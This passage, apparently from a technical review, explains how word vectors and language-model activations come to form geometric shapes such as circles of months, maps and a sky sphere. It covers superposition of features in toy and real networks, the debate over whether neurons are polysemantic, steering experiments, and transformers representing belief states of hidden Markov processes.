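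The bend in the curve of years therefore doesn't reflect a fact about history. The two-dimensional picture also distorts intervals. In the table, 1940 is much closer to 2020 than to 1860, although both are 80 years away. Dyer and Kording (2023) warn in *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* that the most intuitive reading of plots like this one can mislead. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) suggest in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* that the meaningful distance between two values is the length of the shortest path along the curve, rather than the straight line across it.

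### Maps, and why a linear probe can read them

Places vary in two dimensions, and the US states don't form a regular grid, so no simple formula gives their eigenvectors. Karkada and colleagues computed them numerically, assuming that co-occurrence falls exponentially with the distance between the centres of the 48 contiguous states. The leading eigenvectors change slowly across the map, and similar patterns appeared in word vectors, in EmbeddingGemma (a model that turns a whole text into one vector) and in the activations of the language model Gemma 2 2B. The agreement is qualitative, and the team left out Gemma's first component, which mainly picked out states whose names take two tokens, such as New York.

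Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, had found that linear probes can read coordinates and dates from the activations of Llama-2, a family of models from Meta. It may seem odd that a weighted sum can recover the year from a bent and rippled curve. It can because a straight line is itself a sum of waves. For a position x between −1 and 1,

$$x = \frac{2}{\pi}\left(\sin \pi x - \tfrac{1}{2}\sin 2\pi x + \tfrac{1}{3}\sin 3\pi x - \dots\right)$$

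The vectors already contain the sines as coordinates, so the probe only needs the right weights. The first sine accounts for 61% of the variation in x, and the first five together account for 89%. The ripples therefore make an accurate readout possible.

After R sines, the share still missing is at most about 0.61/R. In D dimensions, the number of waves up to a given frequency grows as the D-th power of that frequency, so the squared error with r components falls as $r^{-1/D}$. Halving a probe's squared error therefore takes twice as many components for dates (D = 1) and four times as many for a map (D = 2).

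Karkada and colleagues tested this on word vectors for the years 1900 to 2020, fitting probes to 60 years at a time. The error on those years fell at about the predicted rate. The error on the other years jumped when the number of components reached 60, a sign of overfitting. Adding a penalty on the probe's weights removed the jump.

Ordinary word vectors contain these waves, so a successful probe is weak evidence of what a language model adds. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) ran the same kind of probe on several kinds of vector for the places and historical figures in Gurnee and Tegmark's lists. The table shows how much of the variation each kind of vector explained.

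| Vectors | Coordinates of places | Year of death |
|---|---|---|
| Word vectors, averaged over the name | 50–59% | 42–57% |
| One vector per Wikipedia article | 79% | 80% |
| Llama-2-7B activations | 87% | 78% |

Barenholtz had article vectors for only some of the places and people, so the rows are not exactly comparable. On those items, Llama scored about 11 points higher than the article vectors on coordinates and about the same on year of death.

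Llama's advantage over the averaged word vectors came mostly from assigning places to the right country and people to the right century. The correlation between predicted and true values was only 0.35 for latitude within countries and 0.12 for year of death within centuries. This partly fits the wave account, since slow waves separate distant places well and nearby ones poorly. But the places in a country also share a language, a currency and institutions, which would produce abrupt changes at borders that distance alone doesn't explain.

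When Barenholtz left a whole continent out of the fitting, predictions for places on that continent were less accurate than guessing their average position, whichever kind of vector was used. This is consistent with the wave account, because a sum of waves fitted to a straight line over one range need not follow that line outside it.

### Erasing every pair of months

The proofs so far assume that the vectors have enough dimensions to reproduce M* exactly. Under that assumption, the arrangement of the months depends only on how often they occur together, so removing those co-occurrences should destroy the circle.

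Karkada and colleagues tried this with shorter vectors. They took M* for the 25,000 most common words in English Wikipedia, set the value for every pair of months to zero, as if months appeared together only by chance, and computed 1,000-dimensional vectors from the result. The months still formed a circle in the right order, and their dot products came close to the erased values. The circle therefore can't come only from text that lists months in order.

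This test changed the table but not the text, so a sentence about skiing in January and February still counted towards the link between "January" and "ski". Removing whole sentences, as Chiang and colleagues did for analogies, is a stricter test.

The definition of an eigenvector shows where the months got their positions. Rearranged, it is

$$\phi(i) = \frac{1}{\lambda}\sum_j M^*_{ij}\,\phi(j)$$

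so each word's coordinate is a weighted sum of the coordinates of all the words, with their M* values as weights. "January" gets its place from "ski" as well as from "February".

To check this, Karkada and colleagues built small tables containing the twelve months and a few helper words, again with zeros between the months. Ten seasonal words restored the circle, but with the number words from "one" to "seventeen", the months came out in no clear order. The error shrank as the number of helper words grew, and it shrank faster with seasonal words than with random ones. The researchers chose the seasonal words by how strongly their vectors were related to those of the months, so these words were bound to help most. The comparison still shows that the order of the months can be recovered from their links to other words.

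### One hidden variable behind many words

Words like "ski", "beach" and "hurricane" all depend on the time of year, t. It is a latent variable, meaning that it affects which words appear even when the text never states it. Suppose word i is most common at time $t_i$, and its probability changes over the year as

$$P(i \mid t) = P_i\,[1 + g(t - t_i)]$$

where g is positive near zero, negative far from it, and averages zero over the year. Suppose also that two words appear independently of each other once we know t. Multiplying their probabilities and averaging over a year of length T gives

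$$P_{ij} = P_iP_j\,[1 + K(t_i - t_j)], \qquad K(\Delta) = \frac{1}{T}\int g(u)\,g(u+\Delta)\,du$$

The terms with a single g drop out because g averages to zero. The rest depends only on the gap between the two words' peaks. Translation symmetry, which was previously assumed, now follows from the shared variable.

A numerical example shows why the circle is robust. Suppose g is a cosine of height 0.8, so a word is 1.8 times as common as usual at its peak and 0.2 times as common half a year later. Then K is a cosine of height 0.32. M* is close to K when K is small, so for N words spread evenly over the year, the once-a-year wave has an eigenvalue of about 0.16N.

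If the months were the only seasonal words, the eigenvalue would be 1.92, and erasing the months' co-occurrences with one another would reduce it to zero. With 1,000 seasonal words, the eigenvalue is 160, and the same erasure changes it by at most 1.92. The analogies survived the deletion of word pairs for the same reason, though they depend on two-valued attributes instead of the wave.

Real words violate the independence assumption, since "ski" and "slope" appear together in any month. Karkada and colleagues address part of this by adding two-valued attributes such as gender to the model. The months still form a circle because season and the other attributes end up in separate components. Their argument also doesn't establish what the hidden variable is. Weather, school terms and public holidays all follow the calendar, and any of them could tie words to a time of year.

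### How far language models follow the theory

All the proofs concern word vectors. The evidence for language models is that their activations have similar shapes. Karkada and colleagues gave Gemma 2 2B prompts such as "The month of the year is January" and "In the year 1776", and recorded the residual stream at the last token. The activations for months formed a circle, and those for years formed an open curve.

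Some details differ from the theory. Gemma processes years digit by digit, so 1735, 1835 and 1935 have similar activations despite being a century apart. Even for word vectors, the theory usually mispredicts the overall size of the components. Its predictions for the waves' frequencies and relative sizes are more accurate. The simple version of the proof also assumes that M* has no negative eigenvalues, but the real table has about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones.

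A language model can represent the month "May" separately from the verb "may", but a word embedding model has only one vector for both, and this vector lies off the circle. Storan and colleagues found that only about 16% of the occurrences of "may" in their corpus looked like the month. Keeping only those occurrences raised the match between the months' vectors and the theory from 0.90 to 0.96, where 1 is perfect.

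Gemma can separate the two meanings of "May" as it processes a prompt. When Karkada and colleagues gave it only the name of a month, May was out of place in every layer. When they used the full prompt about the month of the year, the distortion faded from layer to layer and the circle became cleaner. The theory does not explain this process.

It is also unclear why transformers follow pairwise counts so closely. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) reports that attention between tokens, averaged over a corpus, correlates strongly with how often they co-occur. This may be a partial explanation, since attention might carry the co-occurrence pattern into the activations. The evidence is only correlational, however, and nobody in these studies retrained a language model on altered text to see whether its circle of months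 changed.

The theory predicts positions for the twelve months or the seven weekdays, but not for anything between them. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) tested whether the arc from Monday to Tuesday represents the hours in between, using sentences of the form "It was {time} on {day}" with 22 clock times and all seven days. The time of day changed the activations, but 99.8% of the change lay outside the plane of the weekday circle. A circle of weekdays is thus better evidence of seven related points than of a continuous clock. Models also may not use such circles to calculate. In *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B apparently worked out answers about months without using one.

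### Chords and stars

Storan and colleagues extended the argument from calendar shifts to the symmetries of any finite group, which is a set of reversible moves that includes every combination of them, and of continuous groups such as the rotations of a sphere. If M* stays the same when a move replaces every word with another, applying that move to an eigenvector gives an eigenvector with the same eigenvalue. The moves therefore mix eigenvectors only within families that share an eigenvalue.

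Mathematicians call the smallest such families irreducible representations and have worked them out for many groups. For shifts of the calendar, these families are the pairs of waves. Nava and Wyart's argument about swapping branches of a category tree uses the same idea.

Storan and colleagues tested the theory on music, using the 24 major and minor chords in 371 chorales by Bach. The moves were transposition, which raises or lowers every note by the same amount, and inversion, which turns the notes upside down and exchanges major and minor chords. If M* had both symmetries, 19 numbers would be enough to describe it, instead of 300. Those 19 numbers accounted for 82% of its variation, and none of 2,000 random relabellings of the chords accounted for nearly as much.

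The leading components formed the circle of fifths, the traditional arrangement in which C sits next to G and G next to D. The vectors matched the prediction with an average cosine of 0.98, compared with 0.40 for shuffled chords. In ChordBERT, a small transformer trained on chord sequences, the match was 0.91.

The music example also shows that the symmetry determines only which waves are possible, while the largest one depends on the music. With the chords listed by pitch (C, C sharp, D and so on), the slowest wave would place C next to C sharp. The largest wave in Bach goes around five times, which places C next to G.

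In *Sky sphere representation in language models*, Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026) tested whether language models represent the night sky as a sphere. They gave seven open models prompts about 188 stars, constellations and other objects, such as "in star atlases X lies close to". They then predicted each object's position from the eight leading components, using a readout fitted to the other objects. In all but one model, the readout explained 65–85% of the variation in position at the best layers, with a typical error of 12 to 21 degrees, compared with a typical constellation radius of 10 to 15 degrees. With general prompts, such as "the age of X is estimated to be", the sphere almost vanished from those components.

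Berdnikov and Liokumovich asked whether co-occurrence could explain the sphere. If co-occurrence depends only on the angle between two objects, Storan and colleagues' theory predicts a family of three patterns, which form an ordinary sphere, followed by families of five and seven patterns that vary faster across the sky. Berdnikov and Liokumovich found this order in five of the seven models. In one of these, Mistral Large 2, the sphere matched the true positions with an average cosine of 0.92, compared with 0.12 for shuffled objects.

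They then looked for the sphere in text. In four of 24 old astronomy books, co-occurrences followed the angles between objects. Together, these four books gave a match of 0.55, compared with 0.22 by chance. Simulations suggested that matching the language model would take 32 to 64 times as much text of this kind. The comparison is somewhat biased towards the theory, because the researchers selected the four books for a property very close to the one they were testing. A general Wikipedia corpus 130 times larger showed no relation between co-occurrence and angle, partly because many star names, such as Peacock and Mimosa, usually mean something else.

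Co-occurrence in stargazing guides is therefore a plausible source of the sphere in language models. But models can also give many objects' exact coordinates, and could use those when prompted for nearby objects. When Berdnikov and Liokumovich asked for coordinates directly, even the model with the weakest sphere, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, placed over 70% of the objects within one degree of their true positions.

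## How do correlations arrange features when there are more features than dimensions?

A word embedding model only has to give each word a vector whose dot products match the co-occurrence table, but an activation in a language model has to encode many features at once. At a single token, the residual stream might encode the text's language, topic and tone, as well as the word's grammatical role, and later layers need to read each of these separately. If there are more features than dimensions, the feature directions can't all be at right angles, so reading one feature also picks up part of the others. Storing more features than dimensions is called superposition, and the effect of one feature on the readout of another is called interference.

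### Two features in one dimension

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that small networks use superposition when features are rarely active. They trained an autoencoder, a network that has to reproduce its input after squeezing it through a narrow middle layer, or bottleneck. The input f lists the strengths of d features, and the middle layer h has only m numbers, with m smaller than d:

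$$h = Wf, \qquad \hat f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b), \qquad \text{loss} = \sum_i I_i\,(f_i - \hat f_i)^2$$

W has one column $w_i$ for each feature, which the model uses both to write the feature into h and to read it out. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, b is a list of constants, and $I_i$ is the importance of feature i. In the basic experiments, the features are independent. Each is usually zero, much as most topics are absent from any given sentence, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1.

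Without the ReLU, the best the network can do is store the m most important features and ignore the rest. With the ReLU, two equally important features can share one dimension, with weights of 1 and −1. Elhage and colleagues call these features an antipodal pair. When only the first is active, with a strength of 0.8, h is 0.8 and the readouts are 0.8 and −0.8. The ReLU turns −0.8 into zero, so the reconstruction is perfect. When both are active, with strengths of 0.8 and 0.3, h is 0.5 and the network outputs 0.5 and 0, which is wrong for both.

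The pair is worthwhile if the two features are rarely active together. If each is active with probability p, the pair has an average loss of p²/3. Storing one feature perfectly and always outputting the average value of the other instead gives a loss of p/3 − p²/4. The pair has the lower loss whenever p is below 4/7, and at p = 0.05 its loss is about 19 times smaller.

In an experiment with 400 features and 30 dimensions, features also formed triangles, tetrahedra and pentagons. To identify the shapes, Elhage and colleagues calculated what fraction of a dimension each feature has to itself:

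$$D_i = \frac{\lVert w_i\rVert^2}{\sum_j (\hat w_i \cdot w_j)^2}$$

where $\hat w_i$ is $w_i$ rescaled to length one. An antipodal pair gives 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. In a triangle, the vectors are 120 degrees apart and have dot products of −1/2, so D is 1/(1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 2/3. The measured values clustered at these fractions, at 3/4 for tetrahedra and at 2/5 for pentagons. Points that repel one another on a sphere settle into many of the same shapes. The loss works like a repulsion because usually only one feature is active, and any other feature whose vector points in a similar direction then produces a false output. Elhage and colleagues thought there was a good chance that such neat shapes were partly peculiar to their toy model.

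### When interference helps

Features that are independent and equally common are interchangeable, so their meaning doesn't affect which ones end up near each other. In real language models, however, the days of the week lie in order around a circle, and related features form clusters. Apollo Research's *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* argues from this that superposition is an incomplete theory, because a list of nearly perpendicular features leaves out the information in their positions.

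But features of real text are far from independent. Elhage and colleagues had already tested features that are always active together. The network gave them perpendicular directions when it had enough room and placed them side by side when it had less. With still less room, it merged them into a single direction for their sum. This lost information because the features had unrelated strengths even though they were active at the same times.

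Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, showed that correlated features can share directions with little or no loss. They split the reconstruction of a feature into its own signal and the interference from the others:

$$\hat f_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\underbrace{\lVert w_i\rVert^2 f_i}_{\text{signal}} + \underbrace{\sum_{j\neq i} (w_i\cdot w_j)\, f_j}_{\text{interference}} + b_i\Big)$$

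Interference between features is noise when they are independent, but when they are positively correlated, the interference from one feature is evidence that the other is also present.

Suppose two features always have the same strength f, and the network has one dimension for both. If each has a weight of $1/\sqrt 2$, or about 0.71, then h is 1.41f and each readout is 0.71 × 1.41f, which is exactly f. Half of each readout is signal and half is interference. An antipodal pair would be useless here because the features would always cancel. The squared weights add up to 1. Storing the features separately would take two dimensions and a weight of 1 for each, so the squared weights would add up to 2.

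The same saving appears with any number of features. Leave out the ReLU and subtract the averages, so that the reconstruction is $Pf$ with $P = W^\top W$. The best P is the projection onto the m leading principal components of the data. If the data vary only along those components, then $Pf = f$. Subtracting the signal from both sides gives the interference:

$$\sum_{j\neq i} (w_i\cdot w_j)\, f_j = (1 - \lVert w_i\rVert^2)\, f_i$$

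The other features therefore supply exactly the part of feature i that its own vector is too short to supply.

The squared lengths of the feature vectors are the diagonal entries of P, so their sum equals the sum of P's eigenvalues. A projection has an eigenvalue of 1 for each direction it keeps and 0 for the rest, so the sum is m, the number of dimensions. A network that treats interference as noise has to recover each feature from that feature's own signal, so each vector needs a length of about 1 and the squared lengths sum to about d, the number of features.

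Weight decay adds a penalty proportional to this total, so it favours the solution with a total of m over the one with a total of d. A tight bottleneck makes the difference larger. With m = 200 dimensions and d = 10,000 features, for example, the totals are 200 and 10,000. A tight bottleneck also puts more features on each dimension, 50 in this example, which leaves much more interference for the ReLU to remove.

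Real correlations are imperfect, so one of the two features in the example will sometimes be active alone. If its strength is 1, both readouts are 0.5, which is a false positive for the inactive feature. A bias of −0.5 would remove the false positive, but it would also reduce the active feature's output to 0, and it would reduce both outputs to 0.5 when the features occur together. Networks can still combine the two methods, using correlations for most of the reconstruction and the ReLU to suppress the remaining errors.

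### Twelve features with varying amounts of room

Prieto and colleagues tested how bottleneck size affects twelve artificial features arranged in a circle, like the months. To make each example, they picked a point on the circle and switched features on at random, with those near the point more likely to be on. They then trained autoencoders with different bottleneck sizes, with and without a ReLU.

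With fewer than six dimensions, both networks arranged the features in a circle. From six to ten dimensions, the network with the ReLU arranged them in antipodal pairs instead. Six dimensions are just enough for six pairs, and features on opposite sides of the circle are rarely active together, so they can share a dimension with little interference. With twelve dimensions, each feature had its own direction and the features no longer formed a circle.

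Co-occurrence was the same throughout, so it doesn't determine the geometry alone. The symmetry argument for word vectors explains which circles are possible, but in that theory the strongest components always remain as dimensions are added, whereas a network with a nonlinear readout and enough dimensions can discard them.

### Ten thousand words from Wikipedia

For a more realistic test, Prieto and colleagues replaced the artificial features with words from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They took the 10,000 most common words, leaving out ones like "the" and "of", and recorded which appeared in each stretch of 20 lines or paragraphs. Each input is therefore a list of 10,000 ones and zeros, known as a bag of words because it ignores order and repetition. They call the set-up bag-of-words superposition. Its advantage over a language model is that researchers know the true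 features.

With 200 dimensions, the word vectors formed clear clusters for verbs, names, sports and other categories. The science cluster was divided into medicine, astronomy, chemistry and biology. With 800 dimensions the clusters were weaker, but clear clusters returned when the researchers added weight decay, as expected from the argument about squared weights. This evidence comes from looking at two-dimensional maps of the vectors, though three different mapping methods gave similar pictures.

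The months formed a circle in a network with 1,000 dimensions, and principal components computed directly from the text gave the same circle. The network still distinguished the months, since a linear readout recovered 98% of the variation in which months were present. "Christmas" lay in the direction of "December", which helped the network reconstruct it. When "Christmas" was the only word in the input, the network's output for it was 0.2, but the correct value was 1. The surrounding words brought the output closer to 1 in 81% of the test passages containing "Christmas". When all twelve months appeared without "Christmas", their effects on the output for "Christmas" nearly cancelled.

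Rarer words depended even more on their context. The network could hardly reconstruct "Beatles" from the word alone, but it recovered more than half of its variation in real passages, where the band members' names often appear nearby. When those names appeared without "Beatles", the ReLU and a negative bias suppressed the false positive.

The network used correlations more for some words than for others. With 800 dimensions, a linear readout recovered at least half of the variation for the 522 most common words. Another 4,073 words reached that level only with the nonlinear readout. As the researchers added dimensions, the months became perpendicular to one another, while the Roman numerals from I to X, which are rarer, still lay in order. A structure like the circle of months therefore depends on both how common its words are and how they co-occur.

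Clusters are also weak evidence of how well the network stores individual words. Even the words it reconstructed worst, with less than 30% of their variation recovered, fell into sensible clusters. The network had apparently learned what kind of word each one was without learning to detect it reliably. Finding "astronomy" among the sciences in a real model therefore doesn't show that the model represents astronomy precisely.

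Prieto and colleagues also found clusters and a circle of months in a two-layer transformer, but they had trained it to list the words that had appeared so far, so its task was still to reconstruct the input. A language model has to predict the next token and can discard information that doesn't help with this, so it is less certain that the same trade-off between room and weight decay governs its features.

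### Circles that come from a calculation

Some circles appear without any such correlations. When small networks learn to add whole numbers and give the remainder after dividing by a fixed number, as on a clock, they often represent the numbers as points on circles. Yet every number occurs equally often with every other in the training data.

To account for these cases, Prieto and colleagues distinguish presence-coding features, which record whether something such as the word "March" is present, from value-coding features, which record a quantity such as a latitude or the cosine of an angle. If a network encodes the cosine and sine of each number's angle, a plot of those two quantities is a circle by definition, whether or not the numbers ever occur together.

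One small network was trained on arithmetic modulo 113. A second was trained on pairs of large US cities to predict which of eight compass directions leads from one to the other. Its vectors came to encode the cities' coordinates. A linear probe fitted to some cities explained 98% of the variation in the coordinates of the others.

The researchers tested whether the networks used these quantities by removing either the value-coding directions or everything else. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on new pairs.

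| Information kept | Compass directions | Remainder arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 97.9 | 100 |
| Only the value-coding directions | 93.2 | 94.0 |
| Everything except the value-coding directions | 22.4 | 3.1 |

The value-coding directions made up less than a tenth of the dimensions, yet both networks depended on them almost entirely.

The two kinds of feature also behave differently under steering. Moving further along the direction for "French" should make a text more strongly French, but doubling a cosine gives a value that corresponds to a different angle or, if it exceeds 1, to no angle.

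Prieto and colleagues suggest checking the training data to find out what explains a circle. If the items co-occur in the same circular pattern, correlations and limited room may explain it; otherwise, the task probably does. Even then, the training data matter, since the answers to the compass questions contain the whole map. For months in a language model, the test is inconclusive, because people both mention neighbouring months together and do arithmetic with dates. Llama-3.1-8B apparently doesn't use a circle for month arithmetic, which points towards correlations, at least in that model.

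### Are neurons as tangled as superposition suggests?

Researchers originally used superposition to explain the neurons in feed-forward layers. Early work on image models found neurons that seemed to respond to several unrelated things, including one that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Such neurons are called polysemantic. One might hope for each neuron to represent a single thing because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, so rotating the neurons would change the model, unlike rotating the residual stream. When Elhage and colleagues put a ReLU in the middle layer of their toy model, they found single-feature neurons when features were common and polysemantic neurons when features were rare.

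In October 2026, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argued that the field had misread this evidence. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire and had helped find some of the early examples, examined neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B, treating each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. By this count, about 90% had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. Cammarata argues that many neurons that look polysemantic began with one job and expanded into neighbouring ones. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" later also detected "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata describes the 90% as a rough figure that depends on how weak an activation is included and on what counts as a single job.

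Several studies support a milder version of the claim. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which uses only some groups of its neurons, called experts, for each token. Setting the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen experts to zero raised the loss by only 2.9%. Most neurons had one dominant function, though some were polysemantic. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that about 100 neurons are enough to control a model's subject-verb agreement.

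Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), from a fellowship programme at the AI company Anthropic, focuses on what a neuron adds to the residual stream rather than what activates it. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responds to two seemingly unrelated topics, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the Gospel of John, and in both cases makes the token "John" more likely. Neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled. This does not show that each neuron has only one function overall, because a neuron could still do unrelated things on different occasions.

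Even a small share of active neurons can be a large number of neurons. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token if the loss may rise by 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. An explanation of a single prediction could therefore involve hundreds of thousands of neurons, even if each is easy to describe.

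The residual stream has only a few thousand dimensions in a model of this size, so the vectors that 286,000 neurons add to it can't all be perpendicular. Unless a great many of these vectors are almost the same, the residual stream must contain overlapping features, known as superposition, even if the individual neurons are clear. Mixed neurons don't prove that there is superposition, either. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that neurons would also look mixed if the features were perpendicular to one another but not lined up with the neurons.

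Findings conflict more sharply on what happens when a network has too few neurons. The toy models with independent features suggest that unrelated features will share a neuron. Cammarata trained versions of an image model over a 300-fold range of sizes and reports that smaller ones instead used broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car. Correlations could explain the difference. Different kinds of car occur in similar scenes, and Prieto and colleagues found that correlated features share directions when there are too few dimensions. Elhage and colleagues' prediction may therefore be right for independent features but apply to few of the features in real data.

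### Pushing activations along feature directions

Evidence for superposition in the residual stream has come mainly from the success of sparse autoencoders, which can make errors on correlated features. Tests in 2026 instead checked whether models remove interference between features. If a model computes with overlapping features, interference will build up from layer to layer unless the model removes it. A model that removes it should respond more to a push along a single feature direction than to an equally large push along a mixture of two.

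Researchers tested this by altering activations in an early layer of Gemma-2-9B until the activations near the end changed by a set amount. They used 33 directions for properties such as wealth, gender and language, each computed by subtracting the average activations for two contrasting sets of prompts. For a pair of directions, let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be the sizes of the push along each, in units of the push that is enough on its own. The boundary at which the later activations changed was close to

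$$|x_1|^p + |x_2|^p = 1$$

If p is 2, the boundary is a circle and mixtures work as well as single directions. If p is larger, mixtures need a bigger push than single directions do. p averaged 2.42 for the 33 directions and 2.28 for directions from a sparse autoencoder, but 2.03 for random directions and for principal components. Five other models gave similar results for the contrasting prompts.

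The effect is real but small. With p at 2.42, an equal mixture of two directions has to be $2^{1/2-1/p}$ times as large as a push along one direction, or about 6% larger. The averages probably understate the effect, because in a toy model with known features, p fell towards 2 as the tested directions moved away from the true feature directions.

The result fits with both superposition and clear neurons. A neuron that stays near zero until its input is large enough would not respond to weak interference, so the neurons themselves could correct the errors. But a model with thousands of dimensions could have 33 special directions without any superposition, and it might resist small disturbances for some other reason. To establish superposition this way, researchers would have to find more such directions than the residual stream has dimensions. Their early searches for directions with a high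 p mostly found ones that didn't otherwise behave like features.

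## Why does predicting the next word make a model track unstated properties of the text?

The circle of months depends on the season, a variable that links words across a whole body of text, since "ski" and "January" both go with winter. A language model also has to infer the value of such variables in each new passage. Whether "ski" or "beach" comes next depends on the season, the author and the purpose of the text, and the text may not state any of these. Inferring these latent variables from the words so far improves the model's predictions, so training favours activations that encode them.

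### One update worked out

The simplest setting for this is a hidden Markov model, a random process whose hidden state can change at every step and determines how likely each token is. Suppose there are two states. State 1 produces the token A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2, and state 2 does the reverse. After each token, the state switches with probability 0.1. A reader sees only the As and Bs.

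At the start, both states are equally likely. If the first token is A, Bayes' rule gives the probability that state 1 produced it:

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.2} = 0.8$$

The state may then switch, so the probability that state 1 produces the next token is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. The next token is therefore A with probability 0.74 × 0.8 + 0.26 × 0.2 = 0.644.

Without the first token, the best prediction for the second gives A and B a probability of 0.5 each, for an average loss of 0.693. Using the first token lowers the average loss to 0.651. The order of the tokens matters as well as the number of As and Bs, because recent tokens carry more information about the current state. The probability that the next token is A is 0.46 after A then B, and 0.54 after B then A.

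The probabilities of the hidden states, given the tokens so far, are known as the belief state. A single formula covers both steps of the update:

$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}}, \qquad T^{(A)} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.72 & 0.08 \\ 0.02 & 0.18 \end{pmatrix}$$

Here η is the old belief written as a row vector. The entry of $T^{(x)}$ in row i and column j is the probability that state i produces the token x and then changes to state j. The denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1. If the old belief is (0.5, 0.5) and the token is A, the new belief is (0.74, 0.26).

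*Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026) distinguishes the estimate for the state that produced the last token (here 0.8) from the estimate for the state that will produce the next one (0.74). Researchers searching a model's activations for beliefs should look for the second estimate, because the model predicts the next token.

### A fractal in the residual stream

With three hidden states, a belief about the current state is a point in a triangle whose corners each represent certainty about one state. In a process called Mess3, each of the three states is most likely to produce a different token. Observing a token updates every possible belief, which maps the whole triangle onto a smaller, distorted copy near one corner. Repeating this for every possible sequence of tokens produces a fractal of copies within copies.

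In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained a small transformer on sequences from Mess3 and checked whether its activations contained this fractal. They fitted a linear regression from the 64 numbers in the final residual stream to the three correct probabilities. When they plotted the regression's outputs, the predicted fractal appeared in fine detail.

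A regression with 64 inputs might produce the desired picture even from unrelated data, so the researchers ran several controls. When they shuffled the beliefs among the sequences, the regression put every point near the centre of the triangle. When they fitted it to only 20% of the sequences, it was about as accurate on the other 80%. The fractal also emerged gradually during training, becoming more accurate as the prediction loss fell.

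In Mess3, different beliefs give different predictions for the next token, so the model might encode only those predictions. A second process rules this out. It produces two random bits, then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match, then repeats. The second bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the first was, but predicting the third requires remembering the first.

This process has 36 belief states, many of which give the same next-token prediction. Distances between the transformer's representations of these states closely matched the distances between the states themselves (R² = 0.95), and matched the differences in next-token predictions much less well (R² = 0.31). The regression recovered the belief states only when it used all the layers together. This makes sense because the last layer can discard anything that doesn't affect the next token.

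The proof that a model needs the full belief state applies to recurrent networks, which pass a single state from each token to the next. It doesn't cover transformers, which can use attention to retrieve information from earlier tokens. Shai and colleagues therefore treat the claim about transformers as a hypothesis, which their experiments support.

They also didn't test whether the network uses the directions their regression found. *Pretty Linear Liars* (Emneby, Yocum and Allen, 2026) tested this on the same Mess3 network by moving activations to new points in the triangle and comparing the network's predictions with the correct ones for the beliefs at those points. The table shows mean squared errors.

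| How they found the directions | Error in reading the belief | Error in predictions after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 0.000095 | 0.214 |
| Regression with a penalty on large weights | 0.0040 | 0.0020 |
| Training directly on the effects of changes | 0.0032 | 0.0019 |

Ordinary regression gave the clearest picture of the fractal, but the directions it found had virtually no effect on the output. It weights each principal component by its covariance with the belief divided by its variance, so a component that hardly varies can get an enormous weight. In this network, one component with a variance of about $10^{-18}$ accounted for over 91% of the squared weights. Penalizing large weights prevents this.

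So the network does seem to use the belief, but not along the directions that showed it most clearly. Emneby and colleagues chose the size of the penalty by its effect on the output, which makes the match somewhat less surprising. But they had only about a dozen settings to choose from, and they fitted each one purely to read the belief.

### How attention approximates the updates

Bayes' rule works through the tokens one at a time, but attention processes them in parallel. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, worked out what a single attention layer can compute instead. It can start from the initial belief π and add a separate correction for each earlier token:

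$$\pi + \sum_{s} \big[\Pr(\text{current state} \mid \text{token } s) - \pi\big]$$

In the two-state example, an A that has just appeared adds 0.24 to the probability of state 1, and this correction is multiplied by 0.8 for each step further back the A is. After two As, the sum is 0.5 + 0.24 + 0.192 = 0.93, while the exact belief is 0.84. After three As, the sum is 1.09, which can't be a probability.

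The trained transformers did something very similar. Their attention weights fell exponentially with distance, at the predicted rate, and hardly depended on which tokens were present. After the attention layer, the activations formed a fractal that differed from the correct one in the way the formula predicts. The correct fractal appeared only after the feed-forward layer. The task therefore explains the final geometry, but explaining the intermediate one requires considering the architecture.

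### Several hidden variables at once

Real text has many latent variables, and tracking every combination of their values quickly becomes impossible. For N variables with three values each, a joint belief takes $3^N - 1$ numbers, while a separate belief about each variable takes 2N in total. With five variables, that is 242 numbers against 10.

In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) tested whether a transformer represents separate beliefs about several hidden processes or one joint belief about all of them. They ran five processes side by side and gave each combination of their outputs its own token, 432 in all. Nothing in the data showed that a token had five parts. After training, 11 dimensions contained 95% of the variation in the activations, close to the 10 needed for separate beliefs and far below the 135 needed for a joint belief.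 The main model had only 120 dimensions, too few for a joint belief, but models with 480 gave similar results.

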